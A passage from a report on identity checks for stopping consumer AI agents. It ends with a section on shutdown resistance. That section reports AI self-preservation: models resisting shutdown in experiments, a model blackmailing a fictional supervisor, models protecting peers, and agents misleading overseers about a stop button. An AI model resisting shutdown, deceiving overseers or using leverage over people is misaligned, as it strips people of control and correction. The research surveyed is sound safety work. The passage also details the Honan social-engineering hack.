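Some services make these codes the last resort. IDPro, an association of digital identity specialists, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost her password, authentication devices and backup codes loses the account for good. That may be a reasonable way for a discussion site to keep impostors out, but the same rule could leave the owner of an agent with a payment card no way to stop the agent through its provider. She would have to cancel the card and revoke the agent's access at each connected service.

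A user can also name trusted contacts who can confirm a request if the user can't sign in. Ana might choose her sister and two friends. When she asks the provider to stop her agent, the provider would contact them, and they would phone or meet her before confirming. They could recognise her voice or ask about something that isn't in her mail, which a support worker couldn't do.

Requiring two of three contacts to agree can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose, for illustration, that each contact has an 80 percent chance of being available within an hour and a 10 percent chance of believing an impostor, and that these chances are independent. With a single contact, Ana's request would go through within the hour 80 percent of the time, and an impostor's would go through 10 percent of the time. With two of three, the figures would be about 90 percent and 3 percent. In practice the chances wouldn't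 be independent, because all three contacts might be asleep when Ana calls from another continent, or might believe the same cloned voice.

If trusted contacts confirm requests by email, this check has the same weakness as email itself, because an agent with access to Ana's mailbox could write to her sister in Ana's style and ask her to approve. The provider should contact them some way other than email and tell them to speak to Ana before approving. Ana also needs to keep the list up to date, because people name partners as trusted contacts and forget to remove them after a breakup.

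### What an in-person check involves

NIST grades identity proofing on a separate scale, the identity assurance levels (IALs). The scale is meant for enrolling applicants, but a provider could use the same procedures to check a requester's identity before deactivation.

NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets one acceptable piece of identity evidence as the minimum for IAL1, and the company checks the applicant's personal details against a reliable source. IAL2 requires stronger evidence, such as a passport with a chip or two other strong documents. To confirm that the evidence belongs to the applicant, the company can compare her face with the photo or post a code to an address it has verified. She can complete either level remotely.

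A code sent to Ana by post would be out of the agent's reach unless a service scanned her letters and emailed them to her. Using the post makes large-scale fraud much slower, but NIST warns that family members and close associates can intercept the code, and so can someone who has the mail forwarded. A former partner who still lives at Ana's address might open the letter. The code would also take several days to arrive, which is too slow if the agent is spending her money.

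Only IAL3 requires the applicant to appear on site before a staff member. If Ana's provider offered this check, she would take her passport to a secure office, where a staff member would verify the digital signature on its chip and compare her face with the photo. The staff member would also take a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, and check her fingers for glue or putty that could carry someone else's print. The company would keep the sample and send a notice to a verified address, preferably by post.

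NIST also allows the staff member to watch by high-resolution video while Ana uses a kiosk that the company controls. She would scan her passport with the kiosk's own reader, and technicians would regularly inspect the equipment for tampering. This is stronger than a selfie check at home largely because the company controls the camera and scanner, which makes it much harder for a forger to feed in generated video.

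NIST requires that staff be trained to recognise manipulation and coercion, and that they have a discreet way to report suspected fraud. This matters if someone is forcing Ana to restore an agent, since her passport and face would both be genuine. A staff member might notice that a man beside her is answering all the questions, whereas a passkey check would show only that the right person had unlocked the right phone.

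Physical checks are also open to fraud, but IDPro notes that they are much harder to attack on a large scale than purely online checks. An attacker could use a fault like the one at Instagram against thousands of accounts, but would have to send a person with a false document to each in-person appointment.

### A passport and an unnamed account

Even with better staff or scanners, a company can't use a passport to confirm who owns an account that was never tied to a legal name. NIST's authentication rules let a company recognise a returning account holder under a pseudonym, without knowing the person's real name. For example, NDTV Profit reports that Instinct's users can sign up with a phone number. Unless Instinct also collects legal names, the account contains nothing to match against a passport.

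Suppose Ana signed up as "sunflower82" with a prepaid phone number. A stranger could bring his own passport to the provider's office and claim that the account was his. The passport would be real and his face would match the photo, but neither would show whose account it was. Ana's own passport would not show that the account was hers either.

A name on a payment card might help, but the card could belong to Ana's partner, and many people share a name. The provider needs to establish a stronger link before the dispute starts, for example by checking Ana's passport when she signs up and recording the result with the account. If it also kept a biometric sample, as IAL3 requires, it could later compare the woman at the counter with the person who enrolled. NIST lists support for account recovery as one reason for keeping the sample.

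Adding the link later is riskier. An intruder who already controls Ana's account could attach his own passport to it, and a later in-person check would then confirm him as the owner and turn Ana away. The provider should therefore accept an identity document only after a strong login on a device that the owner registered earlier, though the link can be no more reliable than that login.

A user who doesn't want to give her legal name can instead show that she holds the same credentials as the person who created the account. For example, Ana can set up a security key and save recovery codes when she creates the account, then use either one later to prove this. This fails only if she loses the key and all the codes. An identity document can't replace them unless the provider already has her identity or a trusted contact on record.

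No consumer AI service is known to require an in-person check before deactivating an agent. This finding is tentative, because no systematic survey of services supports it and companies may not publish everything their support staff ask for. The Google, OpenAI and Meta pages described earlier mention no in-person check. The most demanding check they describe is the one OpenAI uses for deleting an account, which the user completes online.

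## How much proof to require before deactivation

Phones, bank cards, credit files and internet domain names had controls for remote locking or erasure long before AI agents existed, and the companies that run these controls have had to decide how much proof to require. An attack in 2012 shows the danger of relying on one weak check to protect everything.

### The remote wiping of Mat Honan's devices

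On 3 August 2012, hackers used Apple's tool for lost and stolen devices to erase technology journalist Mat Honan's iPhone, iPad and MacBook. In *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, Honan (2012) reconstructs the attack from Apple's support records and the account of one of the hackers, who explained the method after Honan agreed not to press charges.

The hackers wanted Honan's three-character Twitter name. At 4:33 p.m. one of them called Apple's support line, claimed to be Honan and said he couldn't get into his email. The caller failed the security questions, but Apple gave him a temporary password anyway because he knew Honan's billing address and the last four digits of his credit card. The address came from the public registration record for Honan's website.

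The digits came from Amazon. Its support staff would add a new card number to an account for any caller who knew the customer's name, email address and billing address. On a second call, they would accept that number as proof of ownership and add a new email address. The hackers could then reset the Amazon password and see the last four digits of Honan's real card.

Apple's notice of the password reset reached Honan's mailbox at 4:50, and the hackers put it in the trash. They wiped his iPhone at 5:00, his iPad at 5:01 and his MacBook at 5:05 to keep him from getting back into his accounts. The MacBook held more than a year of family photos that he had not backed up.

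The impostor triggered the first wipe 27 minutes after his first phone call. Honan called Apple at 5:10 and spent an hour and a half on the phone. For much of that time the support worker was looking at the account of a "Mr. Herman", so Honan couldn't answer the security questions.

The fault probably went beyond one careless employee. Apple told *Wired*, Honan's magazine, that its staff had not completely followed its policies. But Apple's support staff twice told Honan that the address and card digits were enough, and *Wired* got into another account the same way a few days later.

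Apple's tool allowed a Mac wipe to be reversed with a four-digit PIN, but whoever ordered the wipe chose the PIN, so only the hackers had it. Honan argues that Apple should have asked owners to register a second proof of identity when they first turned on the feature. A waiting period might also have saved his photographs, since he called Apple five minutes after the last wipe. Apple could still have locked a stolen laptop immediately and erased it a day later.

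### Phone locks and the 2014 California law

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, which prevents anyone from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone without the owner's Apple account details. California then required similar locks on smartphones manufactured from July 2015 and sold in the state.

*Section 22761* of the California Business and Professions Code (2017) treats locking and unlocking differently. Each phone must prompt its user to enable the lock during setup. The lock must survive a factory reset but be reversible if the owner gets the phone back, and only an authorised user may reactivate the phone. A locked phone must still be able to call 911. The law doesn't specify how a company should decide who is an authorised user. Campaigners opposed the bill, and The Register's *Super Cali signs a kill-switch, campaigners say it's atrocious* (2014) suggested that it might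 be bad news for protesters and great news for hackers.

In the 12 months after Activation Lock appeared, iPhone thefts fell by 25 percent in New York, 40 percent in San Francisco and 50 percent in London, according to MacRumors (2015). These figures predate the California law, so they can't be used to judge whether it worked. They are also weaker evidence that Apple's lock reduced thefts than they seem.

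The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellphone 'kill switch' leads to sharp declines in theft* reports that total smartphone thefts also fell, by 16 percent in New York and 27 percent in San Francisco. iPhone thefts fell faster in both cities, as we would expect if the lock worked. In London, iPhone thefts and total smartphone thefts fell at the same rate, so the decline there may have had another cause.

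Policing is another possible cause. San Francisco's transit agency recorded a 77 percent drop in smartphone thefts after more officers began patrolling the system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014). 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* cites police data showing that iPhone thefts fell by 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin but rose by 32 percent in Seattle. San Francisco's district attorney pointed out that older iPhones were not locked by default and that thieves could still sell locked phones for parts.

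Even the number of thefts is uncertain. The committee's analysis gives 2.1 million American victims in 2012, while Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, quotes a report that gives 1.6 million. Both numbers come originally from Consumer Reports. Farrell also notes that people without insurance have little reason to report a stolen phone.

Phone locks deter thieves by making stolen phones harder to resell. Nobody steals an AI agent to resell it, so the theft figures are weak evidence about agents. Attacks on the unlocking step are more relevant. Farrell warned that a reversible lock might leave criminals a way to undo it, and organised thieves now send owners deceptive messages to get their passcodes, according to heise online's *Smartphone thefts in London*. An easy way to restore a stopped agent would probably attract similar attacks.

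In June 2025, British MPs pressed Apple and Google to cut stolen phones off from their cloud services. Apple's Gary Davis replied that this could create new kinds of fraud. According to iDrop News' *UK Government Accuses Apple of Profiting from Stolen iPhones*, he said over 1,000 people a month already try to obtain data from Apple by impersonating others. LBC reports that he also warned that criminals could gain the power to delete people's accounts and use it for blackmail. BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* reports that some of the MPs suspected Apple was delaying for commercial reasons. Davis's argument is plausible regardless of Apple's motives, because a forged theft report would do much more harm if it cut the victim off from her photos and messages as well as her phone.

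### Cards, credit files and domain names

Many banks let a customer who is signed in to their app freeze her card with one tap and unfreeze it with another, with no further proof for either step. This is reasonable because an impostor who freezes her card causes a nuisance, and one who unfreezes it still needs the card or its number to spend anything. Reporting the card stolen cancels it permanently, but the bank usually posts the new card to the address it already has, so a false report doesn't by itself give an impostor a usable card.

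A credit freeze stops a credit bureau from showing a person's file to new lenders, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in her name. In the United States, the bureaus must ask for proper identification before placing or lifting a freeze. For requests made online or by phone, they have one business day to place a freeze but one hour to lift it, since the person may be waiting for a loan. Bureaus traditionally also issued a PIN with the freeze and asked for it before lifting the freeze. That extra proof made sense because a fraudster has much more to gain from lifting a freeze than from placing one.

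Registry locks put the strictest check on changes. A company that owns a domain name normally manages it through a registrar, the firm that sold it the name. Someone who breaks into the company's account there could redirect its website and email. With a registry lock, the registry that keeps the master list of names refuses changes, transfers and deletions until someone lifts the lock. For names ending in .com, the registry first phones an authorised person at the registrar and asks for a passphrase. The website keeps working in the meantime, so a slow check does the owner little harm unless it needs an urgent change.

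These systems suggest that the proof required should depend on how much harm a forged request would do and how much the rightful owner would lose by waiting. Locking a phone or card limits losses quickly, and the owner can undo it, whereas erasing a laptop or transferring a domain is harder to reverse.

### A simple model of the tradeoff

A provider can compare identity checks by estimating the average loss from each request it receives:

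Expected loss per request = *q* · *a* · *F* + (1 − *q*) · (*h* · *d* + *r* · *N*)

In the formula, *q* is the share of requests that are forged, *a* is the chance that a forged request passes the check, and *F* is the harm it does if it passes. For genuine requests, the check takes *d* hours and each hour of delay does harm *h*. The provider wrongly refuses them with probability *r*, and each wrongful refusal does harm *N*.

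All the numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. In this example, 5 percent of requests are forged (*q* = 0.05), and refusing a genuine request costs the owner $500 (*N* = $500). The light check might be an emailed code, and the strong remote check might be a security key or a saved recovery code.

| Check | Chance a forgery passes (*a*) | Delay in hours (*d*) | Chance of refusing the owner (*r*) |
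|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Strong remote | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| In-person | 0.01 | 48 | 0.05 |

Suppose a forged pause does $20 of harm, and each hour of delay costs a genuine owner $50 because her agent keeps making mistakes. With the light check, forgeries cost 0.05 × 0.5 × $20 = $0.50 per request, and delays and refusals cost 0.95 × ($50 × 0.02 + 0.01 × $500) = $5.70, for a total of $6.20. With the in-person check, the total is $2,303.76, almost all of it from leaving the agent running for two days.

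A paused agent does no further damage, so waiting to delete it costs nothing (*h* = 0), but a forged deletion might destroy $20,000 worth of records and work. With these figures, the light check loses $504.75 per request and the in-person check loses $33.75.

The next table adds the strong remote check and a request to reactivate a stopped agent. For reactivation, *F* is what an impostor could do with the restored agent, and *h* is what the owner loses each hour without it.

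| Request | *F* | *h* | Loss with light check | Loss with strong remote check | Loss with in-person check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $20 | $50 | $6.20 | $19.05 | $2,303.76 |
| Reactivation | $5,000 | $10 | $129.94 | $27.70 | $482.25 |
| Deletion of a paused agent | $20,000 | $0 | $504.75 | $64.25 | $33.75 |

The light check is best for a pause under almost any assumption about fraud. The in-person check would do better only if more than 99.6 percent of pause requests were forged.

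The case for checking identity in person before a deletion is weaker, because the formula leaves out the cost of the appointment, including staff, premises and the owner's travel. If that cost is more than $471 per request, the light check is better. The in-person check saves only $30.50 compared with the strong remote check, and a train ticket could cost more than that. On these numbers, a provider has good reason to require strong proof before deleting an agent, but little reason to make the owner travel.

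The result also depends on how common forgeries are. If 1 percent of deletion requests were forged instead of 5 percent, the in-person check would save $78.20 compared with the light check, down from $471. Apple's figure of 1,000 impersonation attempts a month doesn't show how common forged deletion requests are, because Davis was talking about requests for data, and the figure was reported without a total number of requests.

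In practice, an easy check would attract more forgers, so *q* would not stay the same for all three checks. Providers also need to limit retries, because a forger with a 50 percent chance of passing the light check has an 87.5 percent chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. Some losses, such as Honan's photographs of his daughter, are also hard to value in money.

### Easy to pause, hard to delete or restore

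These results support a two-step design. The provider pauses the agent immediately on light proof, then requires strong proof before anyone can delete it or put it back to work. Pausing first makes the second step practical because it prevents most of the harm a slow check would otherwise cause.

At 12:00, Ana could call from a stranger's phone and give her name, her account name and a short, memorised pause code. The provider would stop the agent's current and scheduled tasks and block it from using its access tokens and stored card. It would not tell the caller what the agent had been doing, so an impostor could only interrupt the agent. The provider would then notify Ana through every channel it had, in case an intruder controlled one of them.

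To restore the agent, Ana would use a security key, a passkey or a recovery code, not a code sent to the mailbox her agent reads. Once a restart requires this kind of proof, the pause is in effect a deactivation. If Ana paused the agent from her own phone and wanted it back five minutes later, unlocking her passkey on that phone should be enough. If restarting always required a long procedure, people would hesitate to pause a misbehaving agent.

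For a deletion, the provider could add a waiting period of perhaps two weeks, as far as privacy law allows. Ana could cancel the deletion during that time with any of her strong credentials. A forger would then succeed only by passing the check and if Ana missed two weeks of notices. A waiting period might protect Ana almost as well as a visit to an office, at much lower cost. But it would protect her less if she were in hospital or on a long trip.

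This design also requires the provider to keep the agent's memory for another two weeks. Ana may want that memory erased quickly, especially if she is deleting the agent because she no longer trusts the provider. The provider could erase the most sensitive items sooner, such as stored passwords, which she can replace.

### Repeated pauses and agents people depend on

If pausing an agent requires little proof, someone can stop it repeatedly. Ana's former partner could use her pause code every day if he knows it. One forged pause may cost her $20, but 30 would cost her $600, and she would have to prove her identity after each one. Easy pauses would be especially harmful if reactivation had to be done in person. If each appointment took 48 hours to arrange, he could keep the agent off indefinitely with one phone call every two days.

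The provider can prevent most of this by letting Ana change the rules once she has given strong proof. She could replace the pause code, or require a passkey for any pause in the next month. Requiring a passkey would make it harder for her to stop the agent if she lost her phone during that month, so she should also keep a recovery code somewhere other than her phone. Limiting everyone to a fixed number of pauses would be worse, because the former partner could use up the allowance before Ana had a real emergency.

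Some people would lose much more than $20 from a forged pause. A blind person might rely on an agent to read letters aloud, and someone with memory problems might rely on one to order medicine. With the other numbers unchanged, the strong remote check does better than the light one even for pausing if a forged pause causes more than about $590 of harm. At $2,000 of harm, the loss per request is $55.70 with the light check and $24 with the strong remote check.

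A provider could also offer a partial pause that stops new payments and outgoing messages but keeps reminders and reading aloud. This would suit someone who depends on the agent for daily tasks. It wouldn't help if the reminders were faulty, for example if the agent kept telling someone to take the wrong dose. Owners therefore also need to be able to stop the agent completely, and the provider should ask them at sign-up whether they have another way to get help if the agent is off.

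### Owners who would fail a strict check

If a thief takes a handbag with Ana's phone and passport in it, she loses two kinds of proof at once. She can still pause the agent with her memorised code. Deletion can wait until she has a new passport, but she may need to reactivate the agent sooner to rebook her flight home. Recovery codes kept at home or trusted contacts could let her do that. If only a passport were accepted, she could be without the agent for weeks.

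An owner with a disability may fail the same check every time because they can't hold a phone steady for a selfie, give a fingerprint, speak clearly on a call or travel to an office. The model's 5 percent refusal rate doesn't show this because it is an average over all owners. If a check refused 60 percent of a group that made up 5 percent of owners, and 2 percent of everyone else, its overall refusal rate would still be about 5 percent. The provider should therefore measure refusals separately for the groups likely to have trouble, and offer each group another check of similar strength.

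In-person identity checks are harder for owners who live far from an office. An owner in a city might reach one in half an hour, while an owner on an island might need a flight. A provider could pay post offices, banks or notaries to check documents on its behalf, but every additional location needs trained staff, and a forger can choose the one with the weakest checks. If an agent is already paused, a delay in deleting it matters little, but an owner who lives far away still has to pay for the trip.

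An abusive partner may be the hardest case, because he may hold the account legitimately. Suppose a man sets up an agent in his own name and connects it to his wife's mailbox. She can prove who she is with a passport, but not that the account is hers, so a strict check would accept him and turn her away. Even if she paused the agent, he could pass every test to restore it, and the notice of the pause might alert him to what she had done.

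She needs a different right, the right to cut the agent off from her own accounts. Her mail service can revoke the agent's access once she proves that the mailbox is hers. The agent's provider could also accept a claim from the owner of a connected account and treat it separately from any claim to own the agent. California has begun to address a related problem with connected devices. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) creates "device protection requests" for them and amends a section of the state's Family Code. Whether she goes through the mail service or the provider, she may need to plan for her safety before revoking access, since her partner could notice that the agent has stopped receiving mail.

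After an owner dies, no one can pass a check based on her face, fingerprint or memory, but her agent may continue to renew subscriptions and answer mail. A relative should be able to get the agent paused with little proof, such as a report of the death and the name on the account. If the report were false, the owner could resume the agent with her passkey. Before deleting the agent or handing over its memory, the provider should ask for a death certificate and evidence that the person has authority over the estate. The owner could make this easier by naming someone in advance and recording whether that person may read the agent's memory or only delete it.

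An owner's death may go unreported. The provider could automatically pause an agent, after several warnings, if its owner hasn't signed in for several months. This would also pause agents that people had forgotten about.

### Anthropic's identity checks and the cost to privacy

In April 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI chatbot company to ask some users for identity documents, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). These checks help the company decide who may use Claude, not who may shut down an agent, but they give some idea of how people react when a consumer AI company asks for a passport.

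To verify their identity on Claude, a user has to show an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic doesn't copy them but can look at them on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on this data and asks only for what it needs to verify someone.

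Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 8 July added facial geometry templates, which are measurements that software can use to recognise a face. Some US states may treat these templates as biometric data (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*). A spokesperson said the change applied to a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and was meant to let them appeal (SC Media, 2026, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*). The help page describes a wider scope, including routine checks and access to certain features.

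Critics object mainly to how long the data might be kept and who holds it. Dagens PS's *Anthropic*, a Swedish report, says that Anthropic has not disclosed how long it stores the data. It adds that Persona's code, which was exposed in February, showed that the software can also check people against terrorism lists. The report also connects the policy to the June US order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the order can't be the whole explanation because Anthropic had announced its identity checks two months earlier. Still, a company that holds passport scans could later use them to sort its customers by nationality, even if it collected them for another reason.

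The Free Press Journal reported that some users called the requirement a "dealbreaker" and said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The AI Downside's *'I'll Simply Cancel'* (2026) quotes a user who pointed out that Anthropic couldn't work out his full name and address from his use of Claude but would learn both from his ID. The blog collects complaints about AI, so its selection isn't representative, and none of these reports gives the number of people who left. The user's point still holds, because the check links a pseudonymous account to a real identity for the first time.

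Users can also lose access after presenting genuine documents. In October 2026, The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reported that Claude users had been suspended just after verifying their identity with Russian passports. One of them said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reported that others passed verification with Russian driving licences. Nobody has established why the accounts were blocked, and the cause may be unrelated to the documents, so these cases can't be used to set a refusal rate for the model.

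Anthropic's ID rules would cause trouble in an emergency if a provider copied them for agent shutdown. They exclude digital and temporary paper IDs, which may be all an owner has after a theft. Anthropic has also told banned users that they must log in to reach its appeal form. An owner who has lost her login would need a shutdown form she can open without it.

The model's figure per request can obscure a further privacy cost of an identity check before deletion. Everyone who wants this protection has to link a document to their account in advance, including the many who will never delete an agent. If one user in 100 ever asks for a deletion, a privacy cost of $4.71 per user comes to $471 per request, which would cancel the identity check's whole advantage over the light check. About 31 cents per user would cancel its advantage over the strong remote check.

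A provider could reduce this drawback by making the identity record optional. Ana might accept it because she tends to lose keys and recovery codes. A user who wants to stay anonymous could decline it and keep two security keys in different places.

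## Whether an AI agent would resist being shut down

Shutdown resistance occurs when an AI system's own behaviour prevents or delays a stop. Checking that a stop request is genuine achieves little if the agent then resists it. The failures described so far have simpler explanations. Either work continued on other computers or, in the case of Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, the software may have held back her messages.

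### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

Suppose Ana tells her agent to book a hotel room by 18:00, but someone switches it off at 17:00, before it has booked one. Ana will have no room. An agent that always chooses whatever makes the booking most likely would therefore try to stay on, even if it had no wish to survive, just as it would avoid a booking site that keeps crashing. The same is true if the task is to sort mail or find a cheap flight. Researchers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal because it helps with many different final goals.

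Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument proves less than it seems to. An agent can have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what its user wants. Staying on would help Ana's agent book the room but would go against her wish to stop it. What the agent does depends on how much weight it gives each goal, and the argument doesn't establish those weights. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether people could shut down an AI system that threatened humanity, but his point also applies to a booking agent.

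### Designs for an agent that accepts shutdown

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off. The agent must also not deceive its programmers, should repair a broken stop button or at least report it, and must make sure people can also stop any new agents it creates.

If an agent maximises a numerical score, it is hard to choose the right score for shutting down. Suppose finishing a task earns 10 points, the programmers will press the stop button with probability 0.5, and shutting down after a press earns *c* points. The agent's expected score is 5 + 0.5*c*. Now suppose it could cut the probability of a press to 0.1 by misleading the programmers, but would then do the task slightly worse, for 9 points. Its expected score would then be 8.1 + 0.1*c*, so it would score higher by misleading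 them if *c* is below 7.75.

A large *c* has the opposite effect. If the agent could raise the chance of a press to 0.9 with the same loss, it would benefit from doing so whenever *c* was above 10.25. The agent might then misbehave on purpose to get someone to switch it off.

Setting *c* to exactly 10 makes both outcomes equally good, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the button. This assumes that programmers can calculate the value of the agent's work, which would be difficult for something as open-ended as managing Ana's mail. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because the agent would still gain by finding a form of manipulation that the penalty's definition missed. They had no design that met all their requirements. They also point out that a simple program is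 easy to stop with a button, and that the difficulty begins when an agent can consider interfering with the button.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with agents that learn by trial and error. If a provider's staff interrupt an agent in training whenever it opens a certain shop's website, the agent receives less reward there and may learn to avoid the shop or the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong propose a learning rule under which the agent learns what would work best if nobody ever interrupted it.

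This approach assumes that designers control how the agent learns from each interruption. It removes one source of resistance but gives the agent no reason to keep its stop button working. It may also do little to prevent resistance in a language model that has read about shutdown and can predict its effects without experiencing it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the human free to stop it. Acting immediately amounts to disabling the off switch.

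Suppose Ana's agent is considering a non-refundable booking that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Booking immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent lets Ana decide and she never makes a mistake, she allows a good booking and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent benefits from leaving its off switch working because Ana knows whether the booking is good and the agent doesn't.

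If Ana makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*. This is worse than switching off once *e* exceeds about 0.43. An agent that is more confident about the booking has reason to ignore Ana at a much lower error rate:

| Chance that the booking is good | Value of booking immediately | Value of deferring | When deferring stops being the best choice |
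|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | Ana errs more than 43% of the time; switching off is then better |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | Ana errs more than 18% of the time; booking is then better |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Ana errs at all; booking is then better |

The last row illustrates a result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). A robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if she makes mistakes, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about what she wants. The proof assumes that the human and the robot start with the same beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

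The game does not include impostors, but a forged stop would have the same effect as a human error because it would block a good booking. Suppose Ana never makes mistakes, but an impostor blocks good bookings with probability *f*. At 90 percent confidence, deferring is worth 9 − 9*f*, so booking immediately is better once *f* exceeds about 22 percent. At 60 percent confidence, booking immediately is never better, since a forged stop cannot let a bad booking through. If agents reason at all like this, reliable identity checks would protect users from impostors and also give confident agents more reason to obey.

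*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the related point that a robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. A deeper objection is that the robot must already aim at what is good for the human. Before the game was published, Soares and colleagues had argued that uncertainty doesn't help if the programmers made a mistake in how the agent works out what people want. They imagine an agent designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

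### Thornley's shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets three requirements for an agent: it shuts down when someone presses a button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that these requirements conflict under six assumptions about how the agent makes choices. An agent that fits the assumptions will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

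The most disputed assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad argues that a request to stop can change what an agent believes and what it prefers. If Ana tells her agent to stop, it learns that continuing may do harm. It may also prefer to obey her, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley anticipates this objection and argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike interfering with its button.

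Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way to collect coins in a grid. The agents learned to choose the length of each game almost at random and to play nearly as well as possible for any given length. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game ten. An ordinary agent would choose the long game and collect ten coins, while an agent that chose each length half the time would average 5.5.

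Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue mathematically that agents are likely to resist in unfamiliar situations, but their argument assumes that training does not constrain an agent's behaviour in those situations at all. Thorstad considers this assumption implausible for modern models, which apply what they have learned to new cases. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another.

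### Resistance or conflicting instructions

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known shutdown experiment in September 2025. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported it with the suggestion that models might be developing a "survival drive". Palisade gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

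Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over all other instructions, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 percent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment that supports a less dramatic explanation. The team varied what it told Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

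| Instructions | How often the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; a shutdown warning arrives partway through | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

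Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the low figure in the top row is not a rate of sabotage. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 trials of each version. The team thinks the models couldn't tell which of the user's two conflicting instructions mattered more. Some of Gemini's written reasoning also treated the shutdown message as a possible trick or part of the puzzle.

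Palisade's clearer instructions didn't eliminate resistance in every model, and when Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than DeepMind's own. So a company can't assume that an instruction will work because it sounds clear. Even if an agent stops every time in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, if a million people each stopped an agent once, about 3,000 of those stops would fail.

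Commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what the result meant. One argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would interfere with their goal, but that a clear instruction outweighed this reasoning. If longer training strengthens such reasoning, instructions may stop being enough. Another replied that a model can try to finish its current task without having any general tendency to preserve itself. Under both explanations, models would resist shutdown during an unfinished task but obey a clear instruction, so these experiments can't show which is right. The models' full compliance after finishing their tasks is evidence against a strong survival drive.

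Other experiments are harder to explain as a model trying to finish its task. In a test described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 (a document about a new model's abilities and behaviour), the model blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. Yujin Potter and colleagues found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that every model they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect itself or another model without being given that goal. This is a reason to be cautious about using one AI agent to shut down another.

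The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved research systems that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, not a consumer product. Investigators quoted in *The Law of Stop* concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, which is closer to pursuing a task too far than to trying to survive.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole behaviour, and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. No study scored highly on the last criterion, and the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The reviewers rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not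 the probability that an agent will resist shutdown. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

### Refusing real stops and obeying false ones

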